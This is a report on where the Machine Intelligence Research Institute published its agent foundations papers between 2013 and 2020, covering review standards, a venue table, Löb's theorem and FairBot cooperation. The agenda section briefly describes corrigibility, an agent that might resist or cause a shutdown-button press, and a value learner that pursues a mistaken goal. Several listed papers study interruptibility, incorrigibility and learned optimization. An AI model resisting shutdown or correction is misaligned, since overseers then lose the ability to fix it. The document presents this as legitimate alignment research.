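# Where MIRI's agent foundations papers were published, 2013–2020

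## What MIRI studied and how research papers are reviewed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit research organization in Berkeley, California, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI web page about its research programme, gives its mission as making sure that machines smarter than humans have a positive impact. Between 2013 and 2020, much of MIRI's research was mathematics and philosophy about idealized agents, a programme it called agent foundations. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The papers contain few experiments. Many define an ideal of reasoning or choice and then prove what an agent meeting it could or could not do. The proof is the evidence in these papers, so it matters a good deal who checked it.

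The programme is mostly over. The 2024 and 2025 entries on MIRI's publication list deal with international agreements, AI evaluations and computing power.

### The research agenda

MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They start from three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers to improve it, given that early versions will contain mistakes. They call a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals "aligned".

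Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory by analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the description to see what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general. They chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that were specifically relevant to alignment, and that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems. They left out program verification, for example, because an active community already worked on it. In response to the complaint that some of their topics look like ordinary AI theory, they granted that progress might make all intelligent systems easier to design, but said it would make aligned ones markedly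 easier to design.

The agenda covers six topics. One of them, realistic world-models, starts from a problem Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964, in which an agent receives a stream of bits from its environment and must predict the next one. The agent treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. Solomonoff's agent is outside the world it predicts, but a real agent is part of its world, and nobody had worked out which hypotheses such an agent should consider or how to rank them by simplicity. A related difficulty arises when a designer defines a goal in terms of atoms, such as the amount of diamond in the world, but the agent's model of the world is quantum-mechanical. There must then be some way to locate the atoms in the model.

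In decision theory, the difficulty is working out what would happen if an agent acted differently. A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, but to choose well it must compare that action with others it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent that plays against a perfect copy of itself and uses standard causal reasoning will treat the copy's move as fixed and defect, even though the two programs must make the same move. A better theory would account for this logical link. It would also need to define what counts as a copy, including whether a program qualifies if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language or agrees only 98% of the time.

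Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that logic already settles. The agenda's example is a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine works and still not know where the ball will land, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this state because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Researchers therefore looked for a way to assign probabilities to logical sentences that a limited reasoner could at least approximate. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed one attractive assignment in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no computation can approximate it.

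Soares and Fallenstein use the term Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, for the problem of how an agent can trust its successors. An agent that builds a smarter agent cannot predict everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. The natural ground would be that the successor reasons as the agent does and that the agent's reasoning is sound, but formal systems cannot in general establish their own soundness.

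The two remaining topics are corrigibility and value learning. A corrigible agent cooperates when its designers try to fix their mistakes or switch it off. The test case is a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Value learning is the problem of getting an agent to learn its operators' goals from data. A system that learns from many examples of happy people, labelled good, might adopt the simplest generalization and build animatronic dolls that mimic happiness.

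### One paper, two titles

The agenda is an example of how these papers moved. MIRI announced it on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", together with six supporting papers, one for each topic. MIRI first issued it as its own technical report 2014–8. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of papers that changed substantially after they went online, Soares and Fallenstein edited the text in June 2015 for a Springer anthology, *The Technological Singularity*, and again in July 2016, when they gave it its present title to distinguish it from a second MIRI agenda, on machine learning. The anthology came out in May 2017.

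The six topics stayed the same, but the tone and the order of the argument changed. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the early version, says it is clear that, barring catastrophe, AI will one day match or exceed human intelligence. The later version makes this forecast conditional on continued progress. It also moves the reasons for choosing these problems from the closing discussion to the introduction, and its section on value learning became one on "value specification". Although the later version has a new title, its first page still carries the report number 2014–8, so the number alone does not identify the text. Since the agenda poses problems and proves no theorems, a reviewer could judge only whether the problems were clear and worth pursuing.

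### Who reads a paper before it appears

Colleagues review an in-house technical report if the authors ask them to. MIRI posted its reports on its own website without needing outside approval, and the announcements on its blog invited readers to discuss them afterwards. An in-house report may be correct, but its number only identifies it and doesn't show whether anyone checked it.

arXiv, the public preprint server that most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use, gives each submission one light check before posting it. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, a page on arXiv's site, a subject expert quickly checks that the submission is in the right category and would interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. Moderators do not referee papers or give authors comments on their proofs.

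Workshops are held alongside larger conferences and usually last about a day. The organizers or a small committee read the submissions, mostly to judge whether each paper fits the theme and will start a useful discussion. Some workshops print their papers, while others only post them online. A reviewer may well spot a mistake, but few workshops expect reviewers to work through a long proof.

The main conferences are stricter. The programme chairs send each submission to several reviewers, often three, who judge whether the result is new, interesting and correct. Reviewers have a deadline and other papers to review, and there is rarely time for more than one exchange with the authors. Because of page limits, authors often move long proofs to an appendix, which many conferences don't require reviewers to read. Accepted papers appear in the proceedings.

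A journal has no fixed date to meet, so its referees can take months and can send a paper back for repair more than once. Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* draws on interviews with 95 editors of mathematics journals about how they establish that a paper is correct, and on more than 100 referee reports and other letters. At many journals, as Greiffenhagen describes in a companion article, editors first ask an expert for a "quick opinion" on whether the result is important, and only then look for a referee to check it. Often there is just one such referee, who tends not to go through the paper line by line. Some of the reports and letters show disagreement over whether an argument is a proof at all. Mathematicians accept that refereeing does not guarantee correctness, but they value it because it "adds a bit of certainty" that a paper available only as a preprint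 lacks.

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) point out that mathematicians sometimes rely on published results without checking the proofs, so an error that a referee misses can spread into other people's work. Philosophy journals also use referees, but there is less to verify step by step. A referee there asks whether the argument is sound, answers the obvious objections and treats earlier writers fairly.

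Review varies most among edited books. The editors usually invite or select the chapters and read them for fit and clarity, and some also send them to outside referees. The revision history of MIRI's agenda lists the 2015 text as "edited for" the Springer anthology, with no mention of referees. A chapter from a well-known academic publisher may therefore have had less scrutiny than a twelve-page conference paper.

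### When a conference paper counts as finished

Computer scientists generally treat a paper in refereed conference proceedings as a final publication, and hiring committees count it as one. Conferences in the field review whole papers and reject many of them, and the field moves too fast for most authors to want to wait a year or two for a journal. arXiv's computer science section likewise accepts review by either a conference or a journal under a rule introduced in October 2025, which requires survey articles and position papers to pass peer review before submission (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The Decoder reports that ordinary research papers are exempt.

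Philosophy conferences, by contrast, commonly choose talks from abstracts or drafts and print no proceedings. Speakers present work in progress, revise it in response to objections, and publish the result in a journal. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, for example, presented a paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in March 2017 and were still editing it for *The Journal of Philosophy* in November 2019. Pure mathematicians also rely on journals, while theoretical computer scientists often publish a short conference paper first and then a journal version with complete proofs. MIRI's researchers wrote for all of these groups, so readers from different fields may disagree about whether an entry on a publication list is a finished paper or an interim report.

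### Full and abridged publication

Referees can accept a paper without seeing all of its proofs or main arguments. A full publication is a refereed paper that contains the proofs or arguments for its main claims. An abridged publication is a refereed short version that leaves proofs or main arguments to a longer, unrefereed text.

Suppose two computer scientists prove that a scheduling method never takes more than twice the best possible time. The proof is thirty pages long, but the conference allows only twelve, so they submit the theorem with a two-page sketch of the proof and refer readers to arXiv for the rest. If the conference accepts the paper, it is an abridged publication. The reviewers found the result interesting and the sketch plausible, but they may never have looked at the full proof. If a journal later referees and prints the whole proof, the theorem has a full publication.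 The conference paper would have been a full publication if it had included the whole proof and left out only some examples.

The word "abridged" on a publication list is a weaker guide. MIRI lists "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", one of the agenda's six supporting papers, as having appeared "in abridged form" in a 2015 conference volume, but does not specify what was left out. It also lists "Logical Induction (Abridged)", an in-house report that had no outside referees. The only way to classify a short paper is to check whether it contains the proofs.

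### Löb's theorem

One theorem turns up again and again in MIRI's papers, both as an obstacle to self-trust and as a tool for getting programs to cooperate. It concerns formal systems strong enough to express facts about their own proofs. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for "P is provable in the system" and ⊢ P for the fact that the system proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

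If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

If the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The system can prove this fact about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's theorem answers a question that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Kurt Gödel had earlier studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Martin Löb showed three years after Henkin's question that any sentence asserting its own provability is provable. More generally, he showed that Peano Arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P. This is surprising because everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, so one might expect it to prove that statement for every P.

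Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the point with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose that the hypothesis is false, though nobody knows it, and that the system can prove a minimal statement of trust in itself, that if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system could then prove the hypothesis as well. It would be unsound, because it would have proved something false.

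The short proof uses a standard device, the diagonal lemma, to construct a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", that is, ⊢ S ↔ (□S → P). It also uses three facts about provability: if the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable; if an implication and its premise are provable, so is the conclusion; and whatever is provable is provably provable. The system can use all three facts in its own reasoning. Now assume ⊢ □P → P.

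1. From the construction of S, the system proves □S → □(□S → P), and hence □S → (□□S → □P).
2. It also proves □S → □□S. Together with step 1 this gives □S → □P.
3. The assumption □P → P turns this into □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S, and therefore also proves □S.
5. From □S and □S → P it concludes P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows directly from Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction. Then "if P is provable, then P is true" is equivalent to "P is not provable", which means the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves P, so no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

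Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for readers who wondered why an AI institute kept citing it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes his answer that the theorem shows the simplest form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. An agent that wants to trust a successor with the same axioms needs statements of the form □P → P for many different P, and Löb's theorem rules that out unless the agent can already prove each P. The theorem helps when two programs each look for a proof that the other will cooperate, because □P → P then holds by design and the proof of cooperation follows from it.

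## Every paper and venue, 2013 to 2020

MIRI's publication list has 78 entries for 2013 to 2020. Fifty-nine concern the theory of agents, broadly the subjects of the research agenda. The other nineteen are forecasts, histories, policy papers and general writing on AI risk and ethics, such as Katja Grace's case study of the physicist Leó Szilárd. The counts below exclude these nineteen. Two of the remaining entries each cover both a long preprint and a shorter conference paper, so the 59 entries represent 61 papers.

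To qualify, a paper also needs at least one author who was a MIRI staff member or research associate. Reports that MIRI issued qualify regardless of who wrote them.

### Borderline cases

Some papers are included because of one or two of their authors. "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) is by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, whom MIRI lists as a research associate on its *Category* page for papers. Armstrong also wrote "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" with Sören Mindermann for NeurIPS 2018, a large machine learning conference. Both papers are about agents and meet the inclusion rule, but neither came mainly from MIRI, so they are marked with a dagger in the table.

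*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) also has mixed affiliations. Only two of its six authors gave MIRI as their address. The others worked at Google, the University of California at Berkeley and two smaller companies.

Three machine learning papers are borderline by subject: "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", "Risks from Learned Optimization" and "An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI". This section includes them because they discuss what a trained system would end up pursuing, or how to control it.

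### Errors and gaps in MIRI's list

MIRI lists papers under the year it first released them, which can be well before they were published. "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and Levinstein, is listed under 2017, but *The Journal of Philosophy* printed it in 2020, after MIRI announced its acceptance in the *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Critch's paper on Löb's theorem is listed under 2016, when he posted the preprint. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019).

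MIRI breaks its own filing rule at least twice. "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" is filed under 2015 but began as technical report 2014–7. Kaj Sotala's "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI" is also filed under 2015, but MIRI's *Category* page lists its announcement between those of two 2014 reports. The table dates both papers to 2014.

Other details are out of date or wrong:

- MIRI still lists a paper by two of its researchers as "forthcoming". Kosoy and Appel (2020), in *Optimal Polynomial-time Estimators*, published it in volume 7 of the *Journal of Applied Logics*.
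- The preprint by Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, appears on MIRI's list with "on" in place of "in".
- On its revisions page, MIRI names Levinstein as first author of the journal version of "Cheating Death in Damascus" and adds Tsvi Benson-Tilsen to the authors of "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test". The main list has neither change.
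- There is no technical report 2013–5 on the list, though numbers 1 to 4 and 6 to 10 are there.

The revisions page is incomplete, as MIRI says. Critch's paper was retitled before it appeared in the journal, and "Uniform Coherence" became "Inductive Coherence", but the page lists neither change.

### The papers

"TR" means a MIRI technical report, and the year is when the work was first released. "Full" and "abridged" apply to journals and to conferences with refereed proceedings. A paper counts as full unless a longer text by the same authors presents the same work. The number of full papers is an upper limit because a conference paper counted as full may still rely on a proof in an unreviewed report.

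| Year | Paper | Authors | Final outlet and pages | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems | Altair | MIRI working paper | Unreviewed |
| 2013 | Definability of "Truth" in Probabilistic Logic | Christiano and colleagues | MIRI draft | Unreviewed |
| 2013 | The 5-and-10 Problem and the Tiling Agents Formalism | Fallenstein | TR 2013–9 | Unreviewed |
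| 2013 | Decreasing Mathematical Strength in One Formalization of Parametric Polymorphism | Fallenstein | MIRI note | Unreviewed |
| 2013 | An Infinitely Descending Sequence of Sound Theories Each Proving the Next Consistent | Fallenstein | TR 2013–6 | Unreviewed |
| 2013 | Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Metamathematics | Hahn | TR 2013–4 | Unreviewed |
| 2013 | Computable Probability Distributions Which Converge… | Sawin, Demski | TR 2013–10 | Unreviewed |
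| 2013 | Fallenstein's Monster | Soares | TR 2013–7 | Unreviewed |
| 2013 | Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined | Stiennon | TR 2013–8 | Unreviewed |
| 2013 | The Procrastination Paradox | Yudkowsky | MIRI note | Unreviewed |
| 2013 | Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle | Yudkowsky, Herreshoff | MIRI draft | Unreviewed |
| 2014 | Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Bárász and colleagues | arXiv | Unreviewed |
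| 2014 | Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem | LaVictoire and colleagues | AAAI 2014 workshop | Workshop |
| 2014 | UDT with Known Search Order | Benson-Tilsen | TR 2014–4 | Unreviewed |
| 2014 | Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics | Christiano | TR 2014–3 | Unreviewed |
| 2014 | Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic | Fallenstein | MIRI working paper | Unreviewed |
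| 2014 | Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence | Fallenstein, Soares | AGI 2014, 21–32 | Full |
| 2014 | "Loudness" | Fallenstein, Stiennon | MIRI note | Unreviewed |
| 2014 | Tiling Agents in Causal Graphs | Soares | TR 2014–5 | Unreviewed |
| 2014 | Botworld 1.1 | Soares, Fallenstein | TR 2014–2 | Unreviewed |
| 2014 | Distributions Allowing Tiling of Staged Subjective EU Maximizers | Yudkowsky | TR 2014–1 | Unreviewed |
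| 2014 | Corrigibility | Soares and colleagues | AAAI 2015 workshop | Workshop |
| 2014 | Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI | Sotala | AAAI 2015 workshop | Workshop |
| 2014 | Toward Idealized Decision Theory | Soares, Fallenstein | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2014 | Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests | Soares, Fallenstein | *The Technological Singularity*, 2017 | Book chapter |
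| 2015 | Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings | Soares, Fallenstein | AGI 2015, 156–165 | Abridged |
| 2015 | Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI | Fallenstein, Soares, Taylor | AGI 2015, 60–69 | Full |
| 2015 | Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory | Fallenstein, Taylor, Christiano | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2015 | Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Game Theory in Artificial Intelligence | Fallenstein, Taylor, Christiano | LORI 2015, 411–415 | Abridged |
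| 2015 | Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | Fallenstein, Kumar | ITP 2015, 170–186 | Full |
| 2015 | Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test | Garrabrant and colleagues | AGI 2016, 202–211 | Full |
| 2015 | Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty | Soares, Fallenstein | TR 2015–1 | Unreviewed |
| 2015 | Vingean Reflection | Fallenstein, Soares | TR 2015–2 | Unreviewed |
| 2015 | Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models | Soares | TR 2015–3 | Unreviewed |
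| 2015 | The Value Learning Problem | Soares | *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, 2018 | Book chapter |
| 2015 | Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests: An Annotated Bibliography | Soares | TR 2015–5 | Unreviewed |
| 2015 | An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research | LaVictoire | TR 2015–6 | Unreviewed |
| 2016 | A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem | Critch | *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019, 1368–1381 | Full |
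| 2016 | Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators | Kosoy, Appel | *Journal of Applied Logics*, 2020, 561–675 | Full |
| 2016 | A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem | Leike, Taylor, Fallenstein | UAI 2016, 427–436 | Full |
| 2016 | Safely Interruptible Agents † | Orseau, Armstrong | UAI 2016, 557–566 | Full |
| 2016 | Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals | Benson-Tilsen, Soares | AAAI 2016 workshop | Workshop |
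| 2016 | Defining Human Values for Value Learners | Sotala | AAAI 2016 workshop | Workshop |
| 2016 | Quantilizers | Taylor | AAAI 2016 workshop | Workshop |
| 2016 | Logical Induction | Garrabrant and colleagues | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2016 | Logical Induction (Abridged) | Garrabrant and colleagues | TR 2016–2 | Unreviewed |
| 2016 | Inductive Coherence | Garrabrant and colleagues | arXiv | Unreviewed |
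| 2016 | Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2016 | Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems | Taylor and colleagues | TR 2016–1 | Unreviewed |
| 2017 | A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience | Garrabrant and colleagues | TARK 2017, 221–235 | Abridged |
| 2017 | Cheating Death in Damascus | Levinstein, Soares | *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020, 237–266 | Full |
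| 2017 | Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework | Carey | AIES 2018 | Full |
| 2017 | Functional Decision Theory | Yudkowsky, Soares | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2017 | Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning | Critch | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2017 | Forecasting Using Incomplete Models | Kosoy | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2018 | Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents † | Armstrong, Mindermann | NeurIPS 2018 | Full |
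| 2018 | Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law | Manheim, Garrabrant | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2019 | Delegative Reinforcement Learning | Kosoy | ICLR 2019 workshop | Workshop |
| 2019 | Embedded Agency | Demski, Garrabrant | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2019 | Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems | Hubinger and colleagues | arXiv | Unreviewed |
| 2020 | An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI | Hubinger | arXiv | Unreviewed |

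"Unreviewed" means only that MIRI's list gives no refereed outlet for a paper. The label applies to "Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning" and "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". In the first, Critch asks how a machine acting for several people with different beliefs should shift priority among them over time.

dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, provides a second check for most of the others. Its *Scott Garrabrant* page lists no refereed version of "Logical Induction" under that title, only the arXiv preprint and a report in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, which MIRI omits.

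### Counting papers and results

Several results have more than one paper. MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) calls the workshop paper by LaVictoire and colleagues "essentially a shortened version" of the preprint by Bárász and colleagues. "Logical Induction" has a short in-house version and a conference version, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Treating long and short versions of the same work as one result reduces 61 papers to 56 results. (An agenda or a bibliography counts as one result for this purpose, although it proves nothing.)

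Each cell in the next table gives the number of papers, followed by the number of results in brackets. Each result is counted under the year of its earliest paper and the status of its best outlet.

| Year | Full | Abridged | Workshop | Chapter | Unreviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 11 (11) | 11 (11) |
| 2014 | 1 (1) | 0 (1) | 3 (3) | 1 (1) | 9 (7) | 14 (13) |
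| 2015 | 3 (3) | 2 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 6 (5) | 12 (10) |
| 2016 | 4 (4) | 0 (1) | 3 (3) | 0 (0) | 5 (3) | 12 (11) |
| 2017 | 2 (2) | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 3 (3) | 6 (5) |
| 2018 | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |
| 2019 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) |
| 2020 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| All | 11 (11) | 3 (3) | 7 (7) | 2 (2) | 38 (33) | 61 (56) |

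Of the 61 papers, 21 (34%) passed review, counting workshops but not book chapters. Excluding workshop papers from the reviewed count lowers the share to 23%, and excluding abridged papers instead lowers it to 30%. Excluding both leaves 11 reviewed papers, or 18%. If the two papers marked with daggers are also removed from the total, 9 of 59 passed review, or 15%.

Counting by result changes the share little, to 38% with workshops and abridged papers and 20% without them. "The Value Learning Problem", a book chapter, could arguably be included in the broader count because Soares also presented it at a 2016 workshop.

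MIRI's list gives no refereed venue for any of the eleven agent theory papers from 2013. Fallenstein wrote three of them, and dblp's *Benya Fallenstein* page lists nothing between 2003 and 2014. MIRI's researchers published in journals at the time, but on other subjects. The papers filed under 2013 include a survey of responses to AI risk in *Physica Scripta* and a paper on safety engineering in *Topoi*.

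### The conferences

The AGI conference, an annual meeting on machines with general, human-level intelligence, accepted four of the papers, more than any other refereed venue. AGI-15's *Call for Papers* limited regular papers to ten pages and short communications to four. Both of MIRI's papers there are exactly ten pages long. In *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015), MIRI calls one of them, "Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings", a compressed version of material from a technical report.

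Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov (2015) report in the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that the conference received 72 submissions. The organizers rejected 14 without review and sent each of the rest to at least two committee members, 2.93 on average. They accepted 23 papers as talks (32%) and 19 as posters (26%). "Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" was one of the talks. The committee was well placed to judge the paper because its members included Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.

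UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, covers learning and reasoning under uncertainty and was more selective. In 2015 it accepted 99 of 291 submissions, or 34%. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" and "Safely Interruptible Agents" appeared at the 2016 meeting, for which papers could have nine pages plus one for references. Reviewing was double blind (authors and reviewers did not know each other's names), and authors could respond to the first reviews. Reviewers did not have to read supplementary material.

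LORI is an independent meeting with its own Springer proceedings, so its paper counts here as a conference paper, although LORI is billed as a workshop. It covers logic and its connections with game theory, philosophy and computer science. The 2015 call for papers, sent to the Logic List mailing list, allowed twelve pages plus one for references. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano 2015) is only five pages long, so the general page limit doesn't explain its length, though the organizers may have accepted it as a short contribution. Springer's page for the proceedings, *Logic, Rationality, and Interaction* (van der Hoek, Holliday and Wang 2015), gives the number of papers printed (39) but not the number submitted.

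TARK, the conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, brings together computer scientists, economists and philosophers. Its 2017 proceedings appeared in an open-access series that hosts its papers on arXiv. The fifteen-page paper by Garrabrant and colleagues and the much longer "Logical Induction" are both on arXiv, but only the shorter paper was refereed.

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" takes up seventeen pages of the 2015 proceedings of Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP), a conference for people who build and use software that checks proofs. Ryan Carey's paper on corrigibility appeared in 2018 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which has a much broader audience that includes lawyers and social scientists.

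### The workshops

Six of the seven workshop papers appeared at workshops held alongside AAAI, a large general AI conference. LaVictoire and colleagues presented theirs in 2014 at a workshop on how agents can interact without coordinating beforehand, which closely matched the paper's subject.

The other five went to ethics workshops in 2015 and 2016, which covered a much wider range of topics. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* archive for 2015 includes a paper on teaching AI ethics with science fiction and another on whether a system may lie to persuade someone. A reviewer for such a workshop might know little about utility functions or proof theory.

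Kosoy presented "Delegative Reinforcement Learning" in 2019 at a workshop on safe machine learning held alongside ICLR, a deep learning conference. Soares presented "The Value Learning Problem" at a workshop on ethics for AI that was part of IJCAI, a general AI conference.

### The journals

*The Journal of Symbolic Logic* belongs to the Association for Symbolic Logic and is one of the main journals in mathematical logic. Critch first posted his paper in February 2016, and the journal published it online in April 2019. The printed article is fourteen pages long.

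*The Journal of Philosophy* publishes work in all areas of philosophy. MIRI noted in its newsletter that a poll had ranked it second in quality among philosophy journals. "Cheating Death in Damascus" is thirty pages long there, and the journal accepted it about two years and eight months after it was first presented.

At 115 pages, the article by Kosoy and Appel in the *Journal of Applied Logics* is by far the longest refereed paper of the group with known page numbers. Fitting it within any of the conference limits above would have meant cutting most of its proofs.

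## Cooperation by proof, from a workshop to The Journal of Symbolic Logic

Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove its own soundness, but it also lets two programs cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they won't. The programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code before it moves. Critch uses the payoffs below, with the first program's payoff listed first.

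| | Second program cooperates | Second program defects |
|---|---|---|
| First program cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First program defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever its opponent does, a program gains one unit by defecting, and the opponent loses two. If the players choose moves directly, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own. With access to source code, each player instead chooses a program, and the opposing program can respond to that choice. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. Such a pair can cooperate even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

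### Programs that cooperate only with copies

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Critch calls it IsMeBot. Two copies of IsMeBot earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defecting opponent and earns at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium. R. Preston McAfee had described such a program in 1984, and J. V. Howard had done so independently in 1988.

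But IsMeBot compares text, so if a programmer adds a comment to one copy, the two programs will defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how either one runs. They will also defect if one is written in Python and the other in C++. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard wrote his program in BASIC while McAfee used a formula from recursion theory, so their programs would have defected against each other.

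A programmer could give IsMeBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would have to think of them all in advance. A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the opponent's move, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

### FairBot

Bárász and colleagues developed their alternative at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their program, FairBot, looks for a proof about what the opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. The diagonal lemma allows FairBot's definition to refer to FairBot itself.

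Bárász and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in a version of this case, and reports that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

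Both programs cooperate. To show that the result doesn't depend on identical code, Bárász and colleagues treat the players as two separate programs, FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. As before, □ means "is provable in Peano Arithmetic".

1. By the definition of FairBot, Peano Arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B.
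2. It follows that if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" can be turned into a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so Peano Arithmetic proves A ∧ B.

There is therefore a proof that each program cooperates, so each search succeeds and both programs cooperate. Neither has to move first, because the proof relies only on the two programs' definitions. Vladimir Slepnev had found this result in an unpublished 2012 draft, and Bárász and colleagues reproduced his proof with his permission.

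The argument leads to cooperation only because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If two programs instead cooperate unless they find a proof that the opponent defects, the same five steps show that they defect against each other.

Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. To earn more than 2 against FairBot, a program would have to defect while FairBot cooperated, which would mean Peano Arithmetic had proved a false statement. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the argument in an appendix, which uses Löb's theorem to derive cooperation and then checks whether either player would gain by switching programs.

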